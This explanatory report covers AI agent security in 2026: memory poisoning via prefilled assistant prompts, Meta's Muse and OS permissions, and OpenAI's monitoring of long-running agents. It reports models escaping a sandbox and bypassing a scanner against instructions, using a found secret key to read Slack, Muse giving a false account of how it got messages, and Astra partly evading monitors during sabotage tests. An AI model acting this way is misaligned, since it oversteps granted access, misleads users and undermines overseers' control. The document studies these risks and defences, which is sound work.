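Outsiders can sometimes get text into the user's own input. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these prompts also included instructions to remember the company behind the website, for instance as a trusted source.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in emails over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts meant to plant notes in the assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies in fields that included finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools let website owners easily add a button containing such a prompt, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to gain a place in assistants' memories.

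These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the recommendation, or whether it changed any later answer. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding such links. Still, the report is good evidence that people are attempting memory poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft probably missed many other examples, because it looked only at emails for this count.

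A recommendation planted in an assistant's memory can do harm without sending any data out, so blocking outgoing connections, the usual way to prevent data theft, doesn't stop it. For example, someone might click a summary button on a software company's blog in March, which plants a recommendation for that company, and ask the assistant in June which accounting software to buy. If the assistant favours the company, the user has no reason to connect the answer with the button. The influence is even harder to notice if the product is decent.

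The method also defeats a defence that treats all user input as trusted, because a prompt from a link can look the same to the assistant as one the user typed. The harness would have to record whether each prompt was typed or came from a link, or ask the user before saving anything from a prompt that came from a link.

Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Reviewing memories is sensible where the assistant shows them as a readable list, but according to Das and colleagues, memories stored as a searchable archive of past conversations may give the user nothing to inspect.

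### What the simplest defences cost

An assistant that saves nothing to memory is safe from planted notes, but its memory is useless, so tests of a defence should measure usefulness as well as safety. Das and colleagues measured how often their attack still succeeded and how well the assistant still performed seven kinds of ordinary task. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable archive as its memory.

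| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only what the user writes | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing more in a session once the assistant has read outside text | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session that contains outside text | 0% | 71% |

Of the defences in this table, saving only the user's words seems to offer the best balance of protection and usefulness. The assistant forgets its own suggestions, such as a travel plan it proposed last week, but otherwise works mostly as before. However, this defence doesn't suit a memory that the model edits itself, as Claude does with Anthropic's memory tool, because planted text can lead the model to write the entry.

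The two defences that score 71 percent limit the assistant more than the average suggests. An assistant would get that score by doing five of the seven kinds of task perfectly and failing the other two completely, and under each defence at least one kind of task did fail completely. When the harness blocks sending, the assistant can't read an email and then answer it on its own, which is the main thing many people want from an email assistant.

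Limiting the length of entries is the weakest defense, because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It didn't reduce the attack's success at all when the memory was a simple list.

### Recording where an entry came from

To identify entries that came from outside and block sending at the right time, the harness labels everything the assistant saves after reading outside text. The label stays with the entry, and a session that retrieves a labelled entry can no longer send. Das and colleagues prove that this stops their attack as long as the labels are complete. They would be incomplete if an agent managed to copy outside text into an unlabelled entry.

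A less drastic option is to use the same information to rank entries by the reliability of their source during retrieval. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, this reduced the success rate of split attacks from 52 to 17 percent, presumably because the attack fails if one piece is missing. It did little against dormant instructions, which still succeeded 72 percent of the time.

### Checks at writing and at retrieval

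Torres and colleagues propose a defence that checks each entry twice. Before the agent saves an entry, a language model scores it on factors such as who sent it, whether it contains instructions and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. In the strictest version, another model then looks for signs that the text misled the first. When the software retrieves an entry, a further check can remove it before it reaches the agent.

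The strictest check when entries were written to memory still let through about 15 percent of the planted ones for three of the four models. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't apply the long checklist properly and let 77 percent through. Adding the check at retrieval brought successful attacks below 12 percent, or 20 percent with Llama. In the one memory design examined in detail, answer accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04.

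That is a small drawback, but the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. MemoryDojo's results suggest that tuning the text to the system can change the outcome a lot, and an attacker who knew the checklist could write an email that satisfies it.

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) defines the "last intervention point" as the first step after which a defence can no longer prevent the attack. The paper therefore lets the defence block a text, remove the dangerous part or ask for confirmation before the agent stores the text for later use.

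### Separate stores and user approval

PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, keeps outside text away from the main agent by storing it in a separate part of the memory. The main agent can pass along a reference to an entry but can't read the entry itself. A second model searches the entries on the main agent's behalf. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send anything.

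Before the agent can read an outside value or use it in a sensitive action, someone has to approve that exact value. In the address example, the user would see the supposed new address, their own original request and the source of the information. The researchers give a software-checked proof that an outside value can't reach a sensitive action without this approval, though the proof doesn't cover whether the approval was wise.

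In their tests, the attack succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of cases even when the system approved everything, so much of the protection came from the separation. When a language model made the decisions, no attack succeeded. Letting the agent's own model decide reduced the average score on ordinary tasks by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a hypothetical user who always decides correctly. The researchers haven't yet tested attacks that adapt to the model making the decisions.

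They also haven't measured how well real people decide. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did badly with shell commands, but "Has your colleague changed her address?" is a much easier question, and the user can phone the colleague to check. A mistake would last, though, because once the user has approved an address for sending email, PerMIT lets the agent use it for that purpose again without asking.

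### Expiry dates

Deleting entries after a fixed time would give a planted entry fewer chances to appear. In the earlier illustration, an entry that the software retrieves in 5 percent of sessions has a 79 percent chance of appearing within 30 sessions, but only a 40 percent chance within 10. The defence tests by Das, Gao, Torres and their colleagues didn't include this measure, so its benefits and drawbacks in practice are unclear.

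An expiry date would also delete things the user wants the agent to remember, such as an allergy, unless someone confirms them again. And it wouldn't reliably stop an entry that leads the agent to write new ones. If an agent obeys a planted instruction on day 29 and saves a record of doing so, that record may start a new 30-day period. To prevent this, the harness would have to trace the new entry back to the old one and give it the same expiry date.

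## Meta's Muse, Apple and the permissions of the operating system

In the experiments with planted notes, the agent had permission to read the email that carried the attack. But in September 2026, the journalist Jason Aten said that Muse, Meta's new agent, had read his private messages although he had refused it access. Meta replied that Muse could do this only if he had turned on two separate settings. A few days later, Apple announced that it would tighten one of those settings, though it didn't mention Muse.

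### A personal agent on Meta's computers

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in its own app, on the web or through WhatsApp, and it can send emails, book travel and fill in forms. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, which has a browser and stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Muse can therefore continue a task after the user closes the app. Connectors link Muse to the user's other apps, and the user decides how much each one allows, such as reading email but not sending it.

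Muse also remembers what it learns and uses it to make unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls the dietary restrictions of the user's friends before sending dinner invitations. These details are useful, but they may also reveal the health or religion of people who have never used Muse.

A second agent, Sentinel, supervises Muse. It runs separately on the same virtual machine, and Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Muse also asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and it can use passwords without seeing them. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things and can look through an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do.

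If Muse opens a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger, and obeys it, Sentinel should block the transfer. But as Meta describes it, Sentinel checks what leaves the virtual machine, so it might not be involved when a connector copies data from the user's Mac into the virtual machine.

Sentinel may also miss harmful transfers. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* mentions a security researcher who found that an attacker could manipulate Muse into sending a user's voice recordings to the attacker's server.

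Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data in the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Meta plans to introduce a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can technically access the current version.

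### A suggestion for a column

Aten, who writes about technology for the magazine *Inc.*, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini that he uses to test new agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. On 19 September, Muse sent him a notification suggesting a column about a conversation he had just had in Apple's Messages app, where he and his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, had been discussing the new iPhones. Muse offered to do the research and mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

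Muse had earlier offered to help Aten find article ideas, so he wasn't surprised to get a suggestion. But he remembered refusing it access to his messages and calendar. When he asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse said the Mac app had seen notifications of incoming messages and passed them to the iPhone app. It said it wasn't reading the messages themselves and had no access to his chat history.

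Aten didn't believe this and looked further. He found that a syncing feature "had been activated and synced to row 187,462 of my Messages database". Messages stores conversations on the Mac in a database, which is roughly a set of tables with numbered rows. A program that copies a table typically records the last row it copied so it can continue from there next time. Reading a few notifications wouldn't leave such a record.

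The number is a position in the database, not a count of messages. The copying covered nearly everything in the table if it began at row 1, but at most 463 rows if it began at row 187,000. Even the smaller number would contradict Muse's answer. Aten said he wasn't sure how many messages the figure represented, although an article on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz reports that he took it to mean thousands of items.

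### Two switches

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone responded on 30 September that access to Messages was entirely optional. He said users had to turn on both the Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that lets an app read nearly all of a user's data. Meta added that even a software bug couldn't get around macOS permissions.

Aten replied that Full Disk Access was off on his Mac and that Muse didn't appear in macOS's list of apps for that permission.

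The software developer Manton Reece tried to find out whether Muse could have read the messages anyway. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) explains that he added test code to his own Mac app, Micro.blog, which like Muse runs outside Apple's app sandbox. The code tried to open the Messages database on his computer, and macOS refused because the app didn't have Full Disk Access.

Reece then considered whether Muse might get another program with Full Disk Access, such as the command-line app Terminal, to read the database for it. When he built a prototype, macOS displayed a prompt asking him to confirm that his app could control Terminal. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

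These tests are good evidence for Meta's description of how macOS works, particularly because other developers can repeat them. They are weaker evidence about Aten's Mac, because Reece couldn't examine it or find out how its settings had changed since Aten installed Muse. A permission that was off when Aten looked might have been on when the copying took place.

Meta's claim that no bug could get around the permissions goes too far. *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* describes a developer who found in 2023 that apps could still open his Mail folder after he withdrew their Full Disk Access. He reported it to Apple, which asked for videos and code but closed the case without identifying a security issue. In April 2026, The Eclectic Light Company's *Insent* listed an article on how to open protected folders even when the Mac's privacy settings show access as denied. Nothing connects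 either case to Muse or the Messages database, but they suggest that the settings screen can be inaccurate about what an app can open, which weakens Aten's argument as well as Meta's.

How Muse got the messages remains unproven. Aten may have granted the permission and forgotten about it, which is plausible because he tries out agents on that computer. A confusing screen in Muse may have led him to turn on the connector, or Muse or macOS may have had a fault. A forgotten permission seems the most likely explanation because it doesn't require a flaw in macOS, but it doesn't explain why Muse was missing from the list. If Meta has records of when someone turned on the connector, and on which device, they could largely settle the dispute.

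### An agent's explanation is not an access log

Both sides accept that Muse's own explanation was wrong. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, acknowledged that Muse did not get the information from notifications, but he didn't concede that it lacked permission.

TechRadar calls the explanation a lie, while Reece says Muse hallucinated it, meaning that the model produced a plausible but false statement. Reece's description better fits how these systems work. If ordinary software copied the messages from the Mac and the harness put some of them into the prompt, the model would have seen the messages but perhaps nothing about how they got there. When Aten asked, the model may have produced a likely answer, and notifications are a likely way for an app to learn about a message. This is a guess, but it doesn't assume that the model intended to deceive.

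Other agents have the same limitation. Suppose a user asks an agent whether it opened the payroll file. The agent can probably answer correctly if the tool call is still in the context window. But it may well answer "no" if compaction has removed the tool call, or if a different program opened the file and passed on the contents.

In an access log, by contrast, the software that opens the file records the time, the file and the destination as it does so, and nothing the model produces later changes that entry. A log can also have gaps. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done, but doesn't explain in its launch post whether this includes copying that the Mac app does in the background. For someone in Aten's position, an entry showing that the app had copied 463 rows from Messages would be more useful than a list of emails Muse had sent.

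The Mac's privacy settings don't fill this gap, because they list the apps that have a permission but not what those apps have opened. The iPhone's App Privacy Report does show how apps use their permissions and which internet domains they contact.

Most people will still ask the agent first, because it is at hand and answers in plain language. Muse's answer would probably have satisfied a user who was less suspicious than Aten and didn't know where to find a sync record. A sensible design would have the harness show the relevant log entries, so that the answer doesn't depend on the model's guess.

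### Access to a folder and access to the disk

macOS also has narrower permissions. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that an app needs the user's consent before it can open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or a network drive. A user can let an app into Documents and keep it out of Downloads. Since 2023, macOS has also asked the user when an app tries to open another app's data, and the approval lasts only until the app closes. According to WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy*, apps with Full Disk Access skip this question.

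Full Disk Access covers data from Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups and some administrative settings (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). An app can't give itself this permission, so the user has to turn it on in the system settings.

Such a broad permission exists mainly for backup programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, notes that it largely bypasses Apple's privacy protections so that these programs can work. If a backup program had to ask about each folder, a user might refuse one by mistake and find out only after the disk failed.

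An agent with the same permission works differently from a backup program, which copies the Messages database according to fixed rules and doesn't interpret its contents. If one of the messages reads "send me last year's tax return", the backup program copies that sentence like any other, but an agent may treat it as an instruction. An agent also chooses its actions as it runs, so the user can't know in advance which files it will open or where it will send what it finds. Full Disk Access determines which files the app can open, but not whether the model should delete one or email it to somebody.

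A dishonest backup program could also steal everything on the disk, so this permission has always required a lot of trust in the developer. Trusting the developer is not enough with an agent, because a stranger can misuse it by sending the user a message. An agent that can read the whole disk, open strangers' emails and send data out meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send messages through Apple Messages on a Mac. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that the user has to approve Full Disk Access and two permissions that let an app control other apps. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and doesn't build an index of the user's history. The text stays on the Mac by default, but if the user stores the ChatGPT conversation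 in the cloud, the relevant messages are stored with it and may influence ChatGPT's memories.

These are sensible limits, but OpenAI's software has to enforce them. Once ChatGPT has Full Disk Access, macOS doesn't check whether the user has asked about a message. The plugin uses existing macOS permissions because Apple hasn't built a special interface for it, so a user who wants to find one address in an old text has to give ChatGPT access to nearly the whole disk.

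People also grant Full Disk Access to stop smaller permission prompts. In January 2026, a user asked in Adobe Community's *Adobe InDesign 2026” wants to access data from other apps* (2026) how to stop a recurring macOS prompt. The accepted answer was to turn on Full Disk Access for InDesign, a page layout program. This stops the prompt but also gives the program access to the user's mail and messages. Approval fatigue has a lasting effect here, because the user has replaced a narrow, temporary permission with the broadest one available.

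### Apple's new warning

Apple published its notice on 2 October 2026, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate Beta 2 Now available for Developers* (2026). In the notice, Apple criticised developers for using Full Disk Access in ways that expose files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. Apple named no company, but Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* points out that several desktop agents, including Muse, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Dots, often encourage users to turn the permission on.

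Apple promised that this access would in future require "very explicit user action", but it didn't describe the new controls or say when they would arrive.

Apple's new disk controls first appeared in November, in macOS 27.3 beta 2. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a pop-up that begins "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from" and then names the app. The user then has to review and accept a list of what the app will be able to do, which includes "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data" and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. Apple had not announced a general release date when Engadget reported on the beta.

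The new wording is a clear improvement. "Full Disk Access" sounds like a technical setting, and some users might not realise that it includes their messages. Most people can picture a stranger looking at their deleted photos. The screen should also appear rarely, so users are less likely to approve it out of habit.

Apple has changed the warning but not the permission, so a user who accepts it gives the app the same access as before. The warning describes what an app could do, which is the same for a backup program and an agent. People who need a backup will have to accept a frightening message about a program they have good reason to trust, and they may learn to ignore the warning when an agent asks for the same access.

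### Consent for each agent in Windows

Microsoft is trying to solve the problem by giving agents their own user accounts. Families have long used separate accounts to keep their files apart on a shared computer. Windows can treat an agent with its own account like any other user, who can't open the owner's private files unless the owner allows it.

In December 2025, Microsoft explained how this would work in test versions of Windows 11. The feature was off by default. Even with it on, an agent had to ask before it could access the Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user could always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it, and could choose differently for each agent. But Windows Latest found that the choice applied to all six folders, so a user who wanted help with a report in Documents also had to give the agent access to their photos and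 videos.

| | macOS folder access | macOS Full Disk Access | Windows 11 agents, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives permission | Each app | Each app | Each agent |
| What it covers | Separate locations, such as Documents | Nearly all data, including mail and messages | Six personal folders together |
| How the user grants it | By answering a prompt or changing a setting | By changing a setting | By answering a prompt or changing a setting |

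The Windows design is stricter than Full Disk Access but cruder than the Mac's folder permissions. It also has a gap, because agents can open without asking any folder that all signed-in users of the computer can open, such as the public folders for sharing files.

As of October 2026, Microsoft was still developing the agent accounts, according to Shivam. An agent would start with limited permissions and work in its own space, away from the user's desktop. It is unclear whether users can now choose among the six folders.

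Many agents aren't part of this system. Windows has a settings page for its built-in AI components, but it doesn't list models that people run through other software, such as Ollama or OpenClaw. OpenClaw has its own controls on Windows. During setup, the user picks a read-only, standard or full profile and can then adjust individual abilities, for example by always allowing location access but requiring OpenClaw to ask before each screen capture. These controls are more precise than Microsoft's choice of six folders or none, but the user has to rely on OpenClaw to apply them.

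### What a user can learn from a prompt

A permission prompt works best when the user can predict what will happen after clicking "allow". If a photo editor requests access to the Pictures folder, most people know roughly what it will do there. An agent's actions are much harder to predict, because they depend on later requests, the text the agent reads and how the model responds to both.

Muse's message connector works only if the user also gives it access to the whole disk. Apple's screen describes that access but can't explain what Meta will do with the data. Someone could understand each screen fairly well and still not realise that the two switches together allow software to copy old conversations to a computer in Meta's cloud.

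Proactive suggestions make this worse. OpenAI can promise that ChatGPT reads messages only on request, because the plugin responds to requests. An agent that suggests a column nobody asked for must already have read something. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is. It would help if the setting also showed what Muse has to read at each level.

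Consent failed in Aten's case, whichever account is correct. If he turned on both settings, he approved access to his messages without knowing it, and most users would probably do no better than an experienced technology journalist. If he didn't, the software accessed his messages despite his refusal, and a clearer prompt would not have helped.

Apple could also offer a permission for Messages alone, or for a single conversation. A user could then let an app find an old address without exposing their tax returns. But users would accept a narrower request more readily, so more apps might ask for messages and get them. Still, this seems better than the present system, where a user can share one conversation through the operating system only by sharing nearly everything.

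Withdrawing consent doesn't delete what the agent has already copied. Meta lets users tell Muse to forget something it has learned, but doesn't explain in its launch post whether this also deletes the message the information came from.

### The people on the other side of the conversation

Robles had sent his messages to Aten. Robles would not have been asked for permission under either of the two settings Meta described, or under the new macOS warning. Apple acknowledges in its notice that access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people users write to, but under the new controls only the owner of the Mac is asked for permission.

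The security expert Paul Walsh made this objection to ChatGPT's Messages plugin. He told Sataua that the people he writes to would never learn that a third party had access to the conversation, and he compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout called that word "a little too strong", because the plugin is off by default and the user has to approve it. Richardson is right about the user, but the other people in the conversation haven't approved anything, so Walsh's comparison is closer for them.

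Both men agree that the plugin doesn't break encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, and the recipient's device then decrypts it. An agent on that device reads the decrypted message. If the agent also saves a copy on a company's server, hackers, employees or the authorities may be able to get the text there, even though Apple can't provide it.

An agent can search years of a user's conversations to answer a single question, including messages the user has long forgotten. The people who sent those messages have no control over this. They also can't stop a recipient from taking a screenshot or pasting a text into a chatbot, but in those cases the recipient has picked out a particular message and decided to share it.

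Agents that read messages also become hard to avoid. If one member of a twelve-person group chat refuses every permission on their own devices, but each of the other eleven independently has a 10 percent chance of using such an agent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69 percent. That agent could still read most of what the first member writes in the group.

Asking everyone for consent isn't realistic. A user would have to contact each person they had exchanged messages with over many years, and if one person in a group chat refused, leaving out their messages would make any summary misleading. A notice in the chat that an agent has access would be more practical, though Apple would probably have to build it. People could then decide what to write in future, but the notice wouldn't help with old messages.

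Apple's App Store guidelines require developers to get permission before they send personal data to another company's AI, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. In practice, though, the person using the app is the one who can give or refuse that permission, and an agent that sends data to its own maker's model may not count as sharing it with another company.

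For now, the people in a conversation depend mostly on the restraint of whoever installs the agent. That person can copy the relevant part of one conversation into a chat instead of connecting the whole app, and leave out the names. Some people also run agents on a separate computer, which Engadget says has contributed to a shortage of Mac minis. This protects messages only if they aren't also on that computer. Aten had set aside a Mac mini for testing agents, but his Messages database was on it.

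## OpenAI's monitoring of agents that work for hours or days

Jason Aten had to infer from a sync record what Muse had read on his Mac. OpenAI can find out much more about its own agents because it controls the model, the harness and often the computer they work on. It can have software review everything the agents receive and do.

OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company focused its monitoring on staff use of its frontier models and on large training runs, where a capable model might have access to tools and sensitive systems. It didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools.

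Two events led OpenAI to expand this monitoring. One of its long-running models repeatedly acted outside its instructions. Then, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first event, which involved a model OpenAI had built to work by itself for very long periods. Some staff got access to the model after it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

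In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

The model followed the contest instructions over an explicit limit, even though they were ordinary text it had come across during its work and no attacker was involved. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

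In a second case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the scanner. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

### Judging a whole trajectory

Most controls on agents examine one action at a time, which works badly for a job that lasts several days. Suppose a consultant asks an agent to publish a market report and to keep the clients' names out of it. On the first day the agent opens the client list to check some figures, which it is allowed to do. On the second day it copies its working tables, which include the names, into the report's folder. On the third day it publishes the folder, as the consultant asked.

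A monitor that examines only the last action will find nothing wrong. To detect that the tables contain the clients' names, the monitor has to connect all three steps with an instruction from the first day. It has to evaluate the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of the model's reasoning, actions and results.

The agent may have forgotten that instruction as well. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it behaving as intended for longer.

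OpenAI cites the case of the private solutions to show that a sequence of steps can look unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. But the model had stated, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read those statements could have caught the attempt from a single step. The case therefore supports reading the model's reasoning at least as strongly as it supports reviewing whole sequences.

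The new monitor follows the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This seems a better use of the user's attention than approving each command, provided the alarms are rare and the user can understand several days of work.

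### A small test by the company itself

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", meaning actions that went against what the user or developer intended. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity and restored limited access.

The replay is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new problem. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the share of harmful actions that the safeguards caught, or the rate of false alarms. The tasks also came from the kind of incident that had shaped the safeguards. And the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, because its choices are partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly.

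The "low severity" label is also debatable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, partly by luck. Grading actions by what they could have done would be more useful for judging a monitor.

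OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected such circumvention.

### From an alert to a pause

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a larger system with several stages. In the first stage, detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators that use more computing power examine the model's tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

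OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

If the second half hour starts only when the staff are paged, an hour may pass before anyone stops the agent. An agent can copy a database or delete a folder in much less time. The system is better suited to slower incidents, such as when the long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. The rule for doubtful cases is sensible because it makes stopping the agent the default.

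OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a large expense at OpenAI's scale, which helps explain why the company hadn't monitored everything before.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and extended similar monitoring to customers. The table compares the arrangements. Its last column is based on the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

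| | Long-running model, July | Internal system, August | Customers' use of Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Limited use by staff | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all other use of Astra with tools | Use of Astra with tools in Codex, ChatGPT and one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers |
| Who handles an alarm | The user | OpenAI's staff, for the most serious alerts | The user in some products |
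| What happens to the work | The monitor can pause it | Staff pause it unless they can rule out a problem | The monitor can pause or end it |

The customer system runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the system may also stop legitimate work, including tasks that run for a long time. A user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through the API, the interface for other software, stops without that option.

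### One hundred false alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and 5 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | About 100 | About 104 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | About 9,895 | About 9,896 |
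| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the alerts come from harmful sessions. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 2,000 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

If the company runs these sessions in a single day, an alert arrives about every 14 minutes, and reviewing all the alerts takes 26 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Reviewers will dismiss about 22 false alarms for every real one, and they may well start to dismiss alerts without much thought, as people do with permission prompts. They would probably still notice an obviously harmful session but might miss a subtle one.

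A monitor that caught all five harmful sessions would still produce about 100 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, because there would be only about 10 false alarms and nearly a third of the alerts would be correct.

A second automated stage can achieve something similar. If it dismisses 95 percent of the false alarms but also 5 percent of the real ones, reviewers receive about nine alerts, roughly four of them real. The system then catches about 86 percent of the harmful sessions instead of 90 percent. This is a good argument for OpenAI's multi-stage design, though every stage that removes false alarms can also remove real ones.

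The calculation requires the number of harmful sessions, which nobody knows in practice. If reviewers find four real cases, they can't tell from the alerts whether there were five or fifty in total.

### Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra generate a new one. Another model simulated the results of tool calls. OpenAI's monitor then graded Astra's actions on a scale from 0 to 4.

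Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or uploading private files to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI says the monitor has so far given that grade only in false alarms and in artificial tests of the monitor.

Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, or about 6 for every 10,000 tasks. It also received flags at severity 1 or 2 in 13.6 percent of tasks, or roughly 7,400. A few people could carefully read 34 trajectories but not 7,400, so the severity grading largely determines which ones people see.

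The 34 flags are not confirmed cases of harm. Even if all were false, the false-alarm rate at this severity would be 0.06 percent, far below the 1 percent in the example above. But the count does not include serious cases the monitor missed.

Several of the published examples concern access. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission to do so. In another, it set up a recurring agent with much broader permissions than the job needed. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less often for most other kinds of behavior.

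GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or higher on the same tasks, more than twice as many as Astra. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI takes it as evidence that Astra behaves better, which may well be right. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, and a model might behave better if it knows it is being tested. OpenAI checked for this effect by excluding the tasks where either model showed such signs, and the gap remained.

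A harder objection is that Astra may simply give the monitor less to find.

### When there is less to read

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text "can be far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, opening a payroll file looks the same whether an agent is checking a total or looking for a colleague's salary, but its chain of thought may reveal the purpose.

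Astra's reasoning is less informative for monitoring than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that it tends to be shorter and often lacks the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and measured how often they complied. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to use that control to hide something.

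Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts were alarmed by a change in Astra's architecture. Part of the model passes information through the same layers more than once, which saves computing power but means that some of the reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that this kind of change isn't why Astra controls its written reasoning better. That doesn't fully address the experts' concern, which is about the reasoning Astra doesn't write down.

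OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of the company's systems and hide it from the monitors. A specialised monitor with access to the whole trajectory caught nearly every attempt. The regular monitoring system did less well, and Astra had "some success" in avoiding the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

The need to limit false alarms probably explains part of this difference. OpenAI designed the specialised monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A system that wakes people at night has to be more selective, so it gives some real cases a lower priority.

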